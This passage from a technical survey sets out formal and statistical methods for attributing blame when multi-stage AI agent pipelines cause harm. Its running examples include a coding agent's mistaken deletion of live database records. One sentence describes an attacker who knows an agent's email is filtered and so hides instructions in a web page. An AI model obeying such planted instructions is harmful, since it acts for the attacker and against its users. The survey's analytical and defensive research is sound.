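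Suppose the coding agent runs its unchecked bulk deletion when, as far as it knows, there is a one in ten chance that the session is open on the live database. If the session is open on the live database, the deletion has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the loss, so the agent's degree of blame is 0.1. Its degree of blame is the same in months when the session was open on the test database and nobody lost anything.

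Chockler and Halpern also consider what the agent should have known. If a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies, the doctor's degree of blame is 0 given what he believed. A lawyer could argue that the danger is well documented and that the doctor should have measured the patient's blood pressure. Given what he would then have known, his degree of blame is high. For a software agent, one reasonable standard is the text it received before it acted. If the database tool had reported "connected to live", the agent's degree of blame would rise from 0.1 to 1 by this standard.

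### Blameworthiness and intention

A degree of blame still leaves out what else the agent could have done and how much that would have cost. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare the chosen action $a$ with each alternative $a'$. They start with how much more likely $a$ made the bad outcome, by the agent's own probabilities:

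$$\delta_{a,a',\varphi} = \max\big(0,\ \Pr([A=a]\varphi) - \Pr([A=a']\varphi)\big).$$

They then reduce this number if the alternative would have cost more:

$$\mathrm{db}_N(a,a',\varphi) = \Big(1-\frac{\max(0,\ c(a')-c(a))}{N}\Big)\,\delta_{a,a',\varphi}.$$

Here $c$ is the expected cost of an action, and $N$ is a number larger than any of these costs. The larger $N$ is, the less the costs matter. The overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value over all alternatives. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, then $\delta$ is 1, but the cost brings Bob's blameworthiness close to 0.

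The agent that had to choose between three contacts named Zhang Wei could have asked the user which one to pay. Suppose it thought there was a 60% chance that the coworker was the right one. Paying him then carried a 40% risk of sending the money to the wrong person, while asking carried none. If the cost of asking is 1 higher than the cost of paying, and $N$ is 10, the agent's blameworthiness is $0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.36$. An agent that noticed only one Zhang Wei would see no risk and score 0, though the user lost the same 200 yuan. On this measure, the agent is to blame for a planning error but not for a misunderstanding, unless we also consider what it should have noticed.

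Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention by a similar comparison. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted as it did if the action had made no difference to that outcome. The coding agent that misread "old" deleted the live records to remove inactive customers, so it intended the removal. The agent that typed the wrong identifier was trying to clear the dummy records and would have sent its call even if the call had caused no loss, so it did not intend the loss. The definition assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, but nobody has written down a utility function for a typical language model.

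One could try to learn the missing pieces from data. Hammond and Belle (2018) do this in *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility* for lung cancer staging, managing a team and trolley problems, and compare the results with human judgments. To learn utilities, they assume that people choose an option more often when its expected utility is higher. This is risky when the records come from careless agents, because a system that learns from hundreds of unchecked deletions would assign a higher expected utility to skipping the check than to making it.

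### Sharing a harm rate among stages

All of these definitions judge one event at a time. A company whose agent causes harm in many runs may also want to divide the total among the stages. One way to do this is the Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games. It imagines repairing the stages one after another, in every possible order, and gives each stage the average improvement that its repair adds. In symbols,

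$$\beta_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $n$ is the number of stages and $v(S)$ is the improvement from repairing the stages in $S$. Measuring these improvements takes experiments of its own, so the figures here are invented. Say 20% of runs end in harm. Repairing understanding alone cuts the rate by 6 percentage points, planning alone by 8, and execution alone by 2. Understanding and planning together cut it by 16, understanding and execution by 8, planning and execution by 10, and all three by 20.

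Repairing understanding adds 6 points if it comes first, 8 after planning alone, 6 after execution alone and 10 after both. Of the six possible orders, it comes first in two, last in two, and second after each of the other stages in one. Its share is the average over these orders, $\frac{6}{3}+\frac{8}{6}+\frac{6}{6}+\frac{10}{3} = 7.67$. Planning gets 9.67 and execution 2.67.

The gains from repairing one stage at a time add up to only 16 of the 20 points. Two of the remaining four points appear only when understanding and planning are both correct, and these two stages split them equally. The other two appear only when all three stages are correct, and each stage gets a third of them.

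Researchers have already used this method on language-model agents. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses it to divide responsibility for failed tasks among agents, and *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses Shapley values for steps in a run that affect one another.

The Shapley value has a strong theoretical case. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, restate a classic result that only this method distributes exactly the total, treats equal contributors equally, and never lowers an agent's share when its contributions rise. They measure blame for lost reward in simulated tasks, which need not involve any harm. Their formulas give these results for the invented harm rates:

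| Method | Understanding | Planning | Execution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single repairs | 6 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Shapley value | 7.67 | 9.67 | 2.67 | 20 |
| Banzhaf index | 7.5 | 9.5 | 2.5 | 19.5 |
| Average participation | 3.52 | 3.95 | 2.52 | 10 |

The Banzhaf index gives every group of already repaired stages the same weight. Its total need not match the actual harm, and here it falls slightly short. In one simulation by Triantafyllou and colleagues, all four members of a team do the wrong thing, and the team would succeed if at least two of them changed their behavior. The Banzhaf shares then add up to one and a half times the actual loss. Counting only single repairs gives every member zero, because no member can fix the problem alone.

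### When an improvement brings more blame

Triantafyllou and colleagues also want a method to be performance-monotonic, which means that an agent should never receive more blame for doing better while the others stay the same. The Shapley value can violate this. For example, a planner may often name the wrong database, and the executor may stop following it and pick a database by a rule of thumb instead. The rule is right more often than this planner but less often than a good one, so the executor does better than before, yet the Shapley value can assign it more blame.

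| Stages repaired | Harm rate when the executor follows the plan (%) | Harm rate when it picks the database itself (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 16 |
| Planner | 4 | 12 |
| Executor | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

These figures are also invented. The change reduces actual harm from 20% to 16%, but the executor's Shapley share rises from 7 to 9 points because its rule of thumb would hinder a good planner. Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated grid where one agent steers and another can override it for a penalty. The second agent should receive the least blame when its model of the first is correct, because it then makes the best possible use of its overrides, but it did not under either the Shapley value or the Banzhaf index.

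They prove that no method can be performance-monotonic and also distribute exactly the total, treat equal contributors equally and give nothing to agents that make no difference. Their own method, average participation, does not distribute the full total. In the example it assigns only 10 of the 20 points. It splits the improvement available to each group equally among the members that make a difference to it, then averages over all groups. It satisfies only a weaker form of performance monotonicity. They deliberately accept this under-blaming, but warn that agents that escape penalties for bad behavior may have little reason to improve.

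For a company deciding which stage to repair, the missing points are a serious drawback, and the Shapley value seems more useful. But if the company plans to reward or penalise its component suppliers, it shouldn't use a score that can penalise a supplier for an improvement.

When Triantafyllou and colleagues estimated the agents' behavior from imperfect data and treated the estimate as correct, their Shapley value calculations typically gave an agent too much blame, and the excess grew as the data got worse. Giving each agent the lowest share of blame consistent with the data can prevent this, but it leaves more of the loss unassigned.

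### When later steps respond to earlier ones

Agents react to what has already happened, which makes cause harder to define. According to Qi and colleagues, earlier work on teams of decision-makers showed that much of an action's effect can pass through other agents' responses. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) study the problem in a general model where several agents act over time and each sees only part of the situation (*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*).

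In one of their examples, an assassin poisons a victim's water and would have poisoned it at the next opportunity if it had still been clean. Coding agents behave similarly when they retry a call. Suppose an agent deletes the live records at step 9 and would have tried again at step 10 if they had still been there. Under the but-for test, the cause is, strangely, the deletion at step 9 together with the absence of a deletion at step 10. The Halpern–Pearl definition avoids this by holding fixed the fact that no deletion happened at step 10, which leaves the deletion at step 9 as the cause.

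In another example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because with the poison still in the wine, an antidote there would have worked. But if the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard could not have saved the victim. The same problem arises if a developer filters an agent's email and an attacker who knows this hides instructions in a web page.

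Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore consider what each agent knew when it acted. They start from a smallest set of actions that, if taken differently, would have changed the outcome. An action in the set belongs to the cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the altered run. Otherwise, the action counts as a circumstance to hold fixed. In the retry case, the cause is step 9 alone, and the bodyguard's choice no longer counts as a cause.

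The new methods also change how responsibility is scored. Chockler and Halpern's method gives the assassin a score of 1 if he would have poisoned the water only once, but 1/2 if he would have tried again. An agent could likewise lower its score by being more persistent in its errors. The new methods give a score of 1 in both cases.

Triantafyllou and colleagues measured the effect of these changes in the card game Goofspiel, with 12 actions in a game. In most games, the Halpern–Pearl definition included at least two actions in a cause even though the player would have had different information in the altered game. The but-for test included at least three. Correcting the problems they had identified changed the players' degrees of responsibility, and the largest total change was between 50% and 112%, depending on the scoring method. Nobody has measured how much the corrections would change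 responsibility for accidents.

Exact responsibility scores are also hard to compute. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, approximate the scores with a search method that nearly always beat random and brute-force search in three card games. But when they could not work out the chance events behind a game, even unlimited computing sometimes could not give a good approximation. For a language model, those chance events include the random draws that determined its words, which an ordinary log may not contain.

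### Choosing the variables and what counts as normal

The Halpern–Pearl definition identifies a cause only within a particular model, and people can model the same case differently. Halpern's 2015 paper shows how much the choice of model matters by adding a variable to the forest fire model for "the match fell and there was no lightning". The fire now starts if there is lightning or if this new variable is true. The lightning becomes the only cause, and the match is not part of any cause.

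The same trick works on the deletion where the planner and the executor both named the live database. If the executor's supplier adds a variable for "only the call named the live database", the planner's error becomes the sole cause and the executor's degree of responsibility falls from 1/2 to 0, even though the log is unchanged. Halpern regards this dependence on the model as a strength, because it makes people argue openly about which model describes the case best. That view seems fair if both suppliers can see and challenge the model, but much less so if one of them builds it and publishes only the degree of responsibility.

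The choice of variables also determines what a log has to record. A lawyer trying to show that one shot rather than another killed someone needs evidence that would differ between the two, such as the side on which the bullet entered. Similarly, an investigator needs to know how many records the call at 10:02 and the job at 10:03 each removed to tell their effects apart. If the log contains only the two commands and the empty database, they are indistinguishable in the model, and each gets a responsibility of 1/2.

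Even with the right variables, the equations are sometimes not enough to identify a cause. Suppose an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. The victim survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, just as a fire starts if there is lightning or a lit match. The two cases have the same structure, but few people would say the antidote saved him. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concludes that a definition of cause also needs assumptions about what normally happens. In a later version, an alternative counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually occurred.

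These assumptions are unavoidable when we judge omissions. If none of a hospital's 100 doctors treats a sick patient, any one of them could have prevented his illness from continuing. We blame only the doctor assigned to him, because doctors normally treat only their own patients. Similarly, the planner, the reviewer, the database tool and the administrator who gave the agent access could all have added a check before the deletion. Which of these omissions counts as a cause depends on whose job it was to check.

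Halpern acknowledges that this gives the modeler a lot of freedom, since a suitable choice of what is normal can rule out any cause. He suggests deciding what is normal by drawing on how often things happen, moral judgments, agreed conventions and the law, but these can conflict. If the company's rules require the planner to check the database and it skips the check in nine runs out of ten, skipping the check is normal by frequency but abnormal under the rules. It counts as a cause of the deletion only if the investigator judges normality by the rules.

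## Locating faults statistically, from software to AI pipelines

To apply a formal definition of cause, an investigator needs equations for how each event depends on the others, and nobody has such equations for a new AI system. Programmers have long had a similar problem with programs too large for anyone to understand fully, so they developed ways to search for faults using a program's code or a collection of its runs. Researchers have begun to use these methods on AI pipelines.

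### Program slicing

Slicing works backwards from the point where a failure appears. Weiser (1984), in *Program Slicing*, defined a slice in terms of a chosen statement and a set of variables. A slice is any version of the program, made only by deleting statements, that still gives those variables the same values at that point. Tools find slices by following dependences. One statement depends on another if it uses a value that the other set, or if the other is a condition that decides whether it runs. Weiser proved that no algorithm can always find the smallest slice, so the slices that tools find may include unnecessary statements.

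A static slice covers every possible input, while a dynamic slice covers only the run that failed. *Locating Faults with Program Slicing* (Soremekun, Kirschner and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a function that should return the middle of three numbers but returns 1 when given 2, 1 and 3. Several statements can set the returned value, but only two ran on this input, and the later one contains the error.

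The same method works on the ordinary software around an agent. If the deletion tool took the live database's identifier from a job file, an investigator can trace the identifier back to the step that wrote the file and ignore most of the log. But slicing helps much less if a language model wrote the identifier, because any text in the model's context could have influenced the output. The slice then includes the developer's request, the documentation and every earlier tool result.

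### Delta debugging

Delta debugging removes parts of a failing case to find out which ones the failure needs. Cleve and Zeller (2000), in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, start with a failing case and a working one, which may simply be empty, and list the differences between them. A test of some of these differences can reproduce the failure, pass, or give an unresolved result, such as a program that won't start. Their algorithm then works as follows:

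1. Split the differences into two groups and test each group alone. If one group reproduces the failure, discard the other and start again.
2. Otherwise, remove one group at a time and test what remains. If the failure still occurs, discard the group that was missing and continue with the rest.
3. If neither step helps, split the differences into twice as many groups and repeat.
4. Stop when each group holds a single difference and the failure no longer occurs without any one of them.

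Suppose the coding agent had eight documents in its context. In a copy of the company's systems, it deletes the live records only when it has both document 3, a note that describes inactive customers as "old", and document 6, the connection settings for the live database. Neither half of the documents is enough to cause the deletion, and neither is any of the four consecutive pairs. But the deletion still happens without documents 1 and 2, so the algorithm discards them, then 7 and 8, then 4, then 5, leaving only 3 and 6.

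Cleve and Zeller tried the method on a crash in the Mozilla browser. Reducing 95 user actions to three took 39 tests, and reducing an 896-line web page to one line took 57. In the worst case, though, $n$ differences require $n^2+3n$ tests.

Each difference that remains after delta debugging passes the but-for test, so the method has the same trouble when either of two errors alone would have caused the harm. If the planner and the executor both named the live database, the algorithm would keep one error and discard the other.

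### Spectrum-based localization

Spectrum-based localization needs no analysis of dependences. It records which parts of a program ran in each test and gives high scores to parts that ran mostly in failing tests. Jones and Harrold (2005), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Tarantula Automatic Fault-Localization Technique*, score a part $c$ with the formula

$$T(c) = \frac{f_c/F}{f_c/F + p_c/P},$$

where $F$ and $P$ are the numbers of failing and passing runs, and $f_c$ and $p_c$ are the numbers of each that include $c$. The Ochiai formula, which came from biology, is

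$$O(c) = \frac{f_c}{\sqrt{F\,(f_c+p_c)}}.$$

The Ochiai score of a component $c$ is the geometric mean of the share of failing runs that include $c$ and the share of runs including $c$ that fail. According to the survey *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016), Ochiai locates faults better than Tarantula.

Suppose the coding agent has done its clean-up job 20 times and 8 of those runs ended in harm. These are the scores for three things that appear in the logs:

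| Element | Harmful runs (of 8) | Harmless runs (of 12) | Ochiai | Tarantula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk-deletion plan | 7 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Deletion call | 8 | 12 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Ambiguous request | 6 | 6 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The plan's Ochiai score is $7/\sqrt{8\times 9} = 0.82$. The deletion call occurred in every run, so we can't compare runs with and without it. It therefore gets a middling score even though there is no evidence against it. Tarantula always gives such an element 0.5, and Ochiai gives it the square root of the overall failure rate, here $\sqrt{8/20}=0.63$. If 16 of the 20 runs had ended in harm, its Ochiai score would have been 0.89, still with no evidence against it.

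Half of the runs with an ambiguous request ended in harm, compared with a quarter of the others. This is at least weak evidence that ambiguity contributes to harm, yet Ochiai ranks the ambiguous request below the call. Scoring whole stages makes the problem worse. When interpretation, planning and execution all happen in every run, they all score 0.63. An investigator therefore has to score what the stages produced, such as a bulk-deletion plan, rather than which stages ran.

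Soremekun and colleagues compared 18 formulas with dynamic slicing on 457 bugs in C programs. The highest-scoring statement was the fault in 33% of cases. For programs with a single fault, a programmer would examine 26% of the code on average with the best formula and 21% with slicing. Over all the bugs, checking up to five top-ranked statements and then switching to slicing reduced this to 15%. These figures assume programmers go through a list in order, which real programmers may not do. The Debugging Book, an online textbook, describes a study by Parnin and Orso in which moving the faulty statement up or down the ranking made little difference, because developers searched the code to understand it.

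### When the components are learned

A failed test can show that the live records are gone, but nobody has written down what a correct interpretation or plan should look like. *SemLoc* (2026) describes a similar problem in ordinary software, where a function adds a number it should subtract. Every test runs the same lines, so the spectrum cannot locate the fault. SemLoc asks a language model for properties that should hold at particular lines, checks them while the program runs, and computes the spectrum from the checks that fail. One could do the same with an agent's plans, but the model may propose properties that are wrong or unrelated to the fault.

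Learned components can also behave differently from run to run when nothing has changed. This variation helps spectrum-based scores, which need both good and bad runs, but it makes delta debugging less reliable. If the agent leaves the live records alone after document 3 is removed, the document may have mattered, or the model may have written a different plan this time, so each test has to be repeated several times.

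Diagnosis tools built on language models have this problem too. In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a commercial model changed 48% of its first-choice diagnoses when rerun, even at the setting meant to remove randomness, while its overall accuracy stayed within one percentage point. Stable average accuracy therefore doesn't mean that the diagnosis of any one failure is reliable.

Agents also take much longer to run than most software tests, and no company will repeat a harmful run on its live systems. With few runs, a single outcome can change the ranking. If one of the six harmless runs with an ambiguous request had ended in harm, the request would have scored 0.674 and the deletion call 0.671, putting the request ahead.

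### Repeated runs of agent teams

FAMAS is a tool that makes use of the variation between runs. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, start with one failed run of an agent team and run the same task 20 more times. A language model then turns each log into a list of entries that give the agent, its action and the resulting state. It groups entries with the same meaning, since two logs seldom describe the same web search in the same words. FAMAS scores each group with

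$$S(c) = \alpha\,K(c)\,(1+\beta)(1+\gamma), \qquad K(c) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{f_c}{F}+\frac{f_c}{f_c+p_c}\right),$$

and blames the one with the highest score. $K$ is the ordinary average of the two shares in Ochiai's formula. Of everything the agent did, $\beta$ is the proportion that this action makes up, and $\gamma$ is the proportion of the agent's runs that include it. The factor $\alpha$ raises the score of actions that occur several times in the failed run. Repeats also have a second effect: a run with $n$ occurrences adds only $0.9^{\,n-1}$ to the counts in $K$.

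These additions can favor the wrong action. Suppose that in the 20 clean-up runs, the planner writes one plan per run, the executor makes one deletion call, and the tool puts all the calls in one group. The call then has $\beta=\gamma=1$ and scores 2.8, while the bulk-deletion plan scores 1.74 because the planner wrote it in 9 of the 20 runs. Repetition has an even larger effect. At the setting Ge and colleagues used, occurring twice in the failed run multiplies an action's score by about 7.6. This makes more sense when a team keeps repeating a bad search than when a single wrong call does the damage.

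FAMAS was tested on Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs in which people had marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The runs count as failures because the system did not complete its task, not because it caused harm.

| Method | Agent accuracy (%) | Step accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 23.7 | 14.4 |
| GPT-4o reading the whole log, given the correct answer | 54.6 | 10.2 |
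| GPT-4o reading step by step, given the correct answer | 35.0 | 19.7 |
| FAMAS with the Tarantula formula | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| FAMAS with the Ochiai formula | 54.3 | 21.7 |
| FAMAS | 57.6 | 29.3 |

Tarantula did so badly mainly because of ties. It gives a score of 1 to any action that occurs only in failing runs, so if the team never solves the task, every action scores 1. Ge and colleagues counted a tie for first place as a miss. The other formulas can break these ties, but without successful runs they can only use how often each action occurs.

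FAMAS's lead in step accuracy comes from the long runs. It found the decisive step in 41.4% of 58 Magentic-One runs, compared with 8.8% for the best GPT-4o method. On the 126 shorter runs from automatically generated teams, it found the step in 23.8%, slightly less than the 25.5% for GPT-4o when it read each run step by step with the correct answer. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models.

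An average diagnosis took 105 minutes, and one for Magentic-One took more than four hours. Fewer repetitions would save much of this time but reduce accuracy modestly. With 5 extra runs, FAMAS found the decisive step in 46 of the 184 cases on average, compared with 54 when it used 20 extra runs. Without the added factors, it found 39. Ge and colleagues tried out these factors and settings on the same 184 runs, so the gain may be smaller on new failures.

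### Comparing outputs before and after a disturbance

*SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) tests components without needing their correct outputs. It changes the system's input and checks whether an expected relation, called a metamorphic relation, holds between each component's original and new outputs. For example, adding artificial fog to a photograph may cause an object detector to miss some objects, but it shouldn't cause the detector to report new ones. Likewise, rewording the developer's request without changing its meaning shouldn't change how the coding agent interprets it.

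A component deviates if it breaks any of its relations, and the system fails a test if any component deviates. The failure contribution score of component $i$ is

$$FC_i = \frac{\text{tests in which component } i \text{ deviates}}{\text{tests in which any component deviates}}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{FC_i}{\sum_j FC_j}.$$

If a detector deviates in 80 of 100 failed tests and a classifier in 40, their scores are 0.8 and 0.4, and their shares $\alpha_i$ are two thirds and one third. The algorithm also adds to a component's count if that component runs on only one of the two versions of the input. A "failure" here can be a small change in an internal output that doesn't change the final decision, so the scores don't measure wrong answers or harm.

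Chowdhury and D'Souza tested SETA on the camera system of an autonomous rail maintenance vehicle. An object detector finds signs, signals and obstacles, and passes some of them to five classifiers, one of which reads speed limits. The researchers added simulated weather and image noise to pictures of railway tracks. The detector could not report new objects or change their labels, and each box it drew had to overlap the original by more than 0.9, measured as shared area divided by combined area. The classifiers only had to keep the same label. These are the scores for four of the ten reported disturbances:

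| Component | Brightness | Fog | Snow | Impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Speed-sign classifier | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Main-signal classifier | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.013 |

The other three classifiers never ran. Chowdhury and D'Souza present these numbers as the shares $\alpha_i$, but shares should add up to 1 in each column. The fog column adds up to 0.85, impulse noise to about 0.10 and brightness to 1.05. The detector ranks first under all ten disturbances, but it runs on every image and has more relations to break, so it could rank first even if it were no less reliable than the classifiers.

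They also tested SETA on three image classifiers whose true accuracy they knew. Its estimates were within two percentage points, but they identified the wrong classifier as the weakest because the two worst were only 0.16 points apart. Another trial, on software that reads text in images, measured how often the reading stayed the same but did not divide failures among components.

### The first component to deviate

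Chowdhury and D'Souza warn against simply blaming the first component that breaks a relation, an approach much like NovaPlan's rule of blaming the first stage whose output the next stage can't use. Because no set of relations covers every possible error, an earlier component may make a subtle error that breaks none of its relations but causes a later component to break one of its own. In their example, an error in locating the track leads the vehicle's object detector to miss something. A misread request can also go undetected, as it does under NovaPlan's rule, and the planner is then blamed for it.

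Chowdhury and D'Souza propose counting deviations over many tests instead, but this only partly solves the problem. If the agent misreads "old" in the same way however the developer words the request, its interpretation never changes and never counts as a deviation. The planner's deviations are still counted, even when they are only responses to a bad interpretation. The count helps if the earlier component sometimes makes errors large enough to break a relation. Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that their scores show correlation, not cause. They also ran every component deterministically. With a language model, one would first have to measure how often the output changes when the input stays the same.

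### From many runs to one incident

The bulk-deletion plan's score of 0.82 is a good reason to examine planning first, but it doesn't show what happened in any one run. One of the eight harmful runs did not contain the plan, so something else caused that loss. In the other seven, the plan may be a result of an earlier error. The Debugging Book has an example of this in a program that strips formatting from text. The line with the highest score runs only in the failing test, but the fault is in the condition that sends the program there. Similarly, the agent may resort to bulk deletion mostly when it has misunderstood an ambiguous request.

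If the runs with and without the plan were otherwise alike, we could also estimate how many of the seven harmful outcomes depended on the plan. Only 1 of the 11 runs without the plan ended in harm. At that rate, we would expect about 0.8 of the 9 runs with the plan to have ended in harm anyway, so about six of the seven harmful outcomes, or possibly all seven, would not have happened without the plan. An insurer who covers many such losses could use that estimate, although it is based on very few runs. A customer whose records disappeared in one of the seven runs still can't tell whether the plan was responsible for her loss. To find out, someone has to examine the log of that run or run the case again with a better plan.

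## Repairing one stage and running the system again

A repair test replaces one stage's output with a correct one, runs the later stages on it, and measures how the final outcome changes. After the deletion, an investigator could give the agent a plan that includes a database check, run it in a copy of the company's systems, and see whether the records survive. The investigator can't learn this from scores based on past runs, because nobody changed anything in those runs.

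In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2017), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues developed the test for systems made of several learned components. Parikh and Zitnick had already replaced individual components with people in 2011, to measure how much each component's flaws reduced the whole system's performance. Nushi and colleagues instead asked people to make the kinds of corrections that engineers might later build in.

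### Correcting an image captioning system

The example system writes captions for photographs in three steps. A detector lists words for the objects and activities it finds, each with a confidence score. A language model turns the words into 500 likely sentences without using the photograph. A reranker then compares those sentences with the photograph and picks one.

Paid online workers corrected each component's output for 1,000 images. They added words to the detector's list and removed others, threw out sentences that were clumsy or made no sense, and chose the best caption from the reranker's top ten. The rest of the system then ran as usual, and workers rated the new captions from 1 to 5. A caption counted as satisfactory if most of its raters gave it a 4 or 5.

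| Repair | Satisfactory captions (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8 |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1 |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1 |
| Detector, both | 68.0 |
| Language model | 59.3 |
| Reranker | 73.6 |
| All three components | 86.9 |

The system's designers had expected improvements to the detector to help more than improvements to the reranker. But a better word list still has to pass through the language model, which often can't use it. In one image, the list correctly included "horse" both before and after the repair, but the scene was so unusual that none of the model's sentences described it. A correction to the reranker goes straight into the final caption, though it can help only if one of the top ten captions is good, which was true for 80.8% of the images.

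A large gain from repairing a component doesn't mean that the component made most of the errors, because, as with the bulk deletion, a correction may help at a different stage from the one where the error began. For one photograph, the detector listed a blender that wasn't there, with a low confidence of 0.57. The language model then wrote "a blender sitting on top of a cake", and the reranker chose that sentence. If a worker had picked a caption without the blender, the gain would have counted as the reranker's, even though the detector made the first error.

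The full set of corrections and ratings cost $1,850. The ratings measure the quality of captions, not harm.

### When a repair makes the result worse

Correcting only the activities slightly lowered the share of satisfactory captions, from 57.8% to 57.1%. The difference is seven images and could be chance, but individual cases show how a repair can cause a new error. The system captioned one photograph "a teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", although the photograph contained no computer. After workers removed the computer from the word list, the new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear. The language model gave a bear wearing glasses a low probability, so it added a person who was not in the photograph.

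Nushi and colleagues use the term "entanglement" when, as here, the effect of repairing one component depends on the state of another. The three separate repairs gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points, or 27.5 in total, and repairing everything gained 29.1. The components therefore look nearly independent on average, but repairs that help each other on some images can offset repairs that interfere with each other on others.

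*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) contrasts the captioning system with tax software. A module that computes deductions is either right or wrong for the income figure it receives, so a programmer can check each module against its own input. Fixing one module may expose a bug in another, but it shouldn't make correct results wrong. Learned components have no specification that defines the right output for each input, and some learn to compensate for the usual mistakes of neighbouring components.

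Repairing only one stage can be dangerous when the output is an action. Suppose a planner often confuses the names of the live and test databases, and the company has trained the executor to swap them. If an engineer repairs only the planner, the executor will swap two correct names and delete live records. To find such cases, the company has to test combinations of repairs. Three stages give eight combinations, including no repair, and computing Shapley shares requires results from all eight.

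### Supplying the plan so that only execution can fail

Researchers can isolate execution in a language model by giving it a correct plan and all the knowledge it needs. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by giving the model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The words were the plan, so the model didn't have to make any decisions.

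All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best one in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had the right total in fewer than half of its runs within 15 turns. Some of this is simple arithmetic. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$ and never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with probability $s$ is about

$$H_s(p) = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

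A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy has an even chance of completing 693. So an agent with a perfect plan can still fail a long task through execution errors alone.

The models did worse than this formula predicts because their accuracy fell as the run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the models' earlier answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a completely correct history, the largest models were still nearly perfect. The models made more new errors as the researchers put more errors into the history. This complicates attribution, since an agent's wrong identifier at step 40 may result partly from its mistakes at steps 10 and 20.

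Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have this problem. In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list on which each model was right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. There seem to be no published results for newer models, so these figures are weak evidence of how well current ones execute a plan.

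*LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) tested different kinds of help separately in three simple games. A program could give the agent the next step of an optimal plan, give it the exact current state, or replace its long history with a short summary. Help with planning consistently improved success, while the value of the other kinds depended on the game and the model. Giving the agent the current state is close to repairing a misunderstanding of the situation. However, the games had clear instructions, so the experiment couldn't test the effect of repairing a misread request.

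Researchers can also swap one planner for another. *Alpha* (2026) compared a scripted planner with a language model on 75 matched pairs of robot manipulation trials. The scripted planner succeeded in 48 trials and the language model in 33. The whole gap came from 15 pairs in which the researchers had deliberately corrupted the planner's output. In the other 60 pairs, each planner succeeded 33 times, so the totals don't show that the language model was bad at planning.

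### Agents that don't follow their own plans

A repaired plan helps only if the agent follows it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had agents write a plan and then act one step at a time with the plan in view. On household, web and software-repair tasks, the agents carried out the planned steps in order in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and the tasks (the paper's abstract gives the lower figure as 22%). On a fourth set of tasks, with mostly short plans, the range was 42% to 68%. These figures are rough because two people who checked a sample of runs often disagreed about whether the agent had kept to its plan (kappa = 0.35).

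Oota and colleagues then built separate executors for four kinds of plan. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 0.48 with the generic executor to 0.92 with the best of the four. That executor writes several plans, tries each one, and has a judge pick the most promising attempt, so the gain may not come only from following the plan. When the generic agent also got three attempts and the same judge, this executor's success rate was still 0.12 to 0.38 higher, depending on the model.

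The executor that wrote a single plan and followed it without changes reached only 0.56, which is probably a better estimate of what following a plan adds. This still isn't a clean test of repairing one stage, because the executors also wrote their own plans. A coding agent also can't try three deletions on a live database and keep the best result.

### Stages that repair one another

Later stages sometimes repair earlier errors without an investigator's help. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, recorded this in a chain of three models answering multiple-choice questions. A planner proposed an answer, an executor solved the question with that answer in view, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak compared every answer with the correct one to see which stage had repaired a wrong answer and which had spoiled a right one. The paper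 uses "harm" to mean spoiling a right answer, not injury to a person.

Claude Sonnet 4 was more useful as executor than as critic. As executor, it had a repair rate of 10.0% and spoiled answers at a rate of 0.25%, compared with 3.0% and 1.9% as critic. As planner, GPT-4o gave a wrong answer in 40.5% of cases on AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, but in only 11.0% on programming questions.

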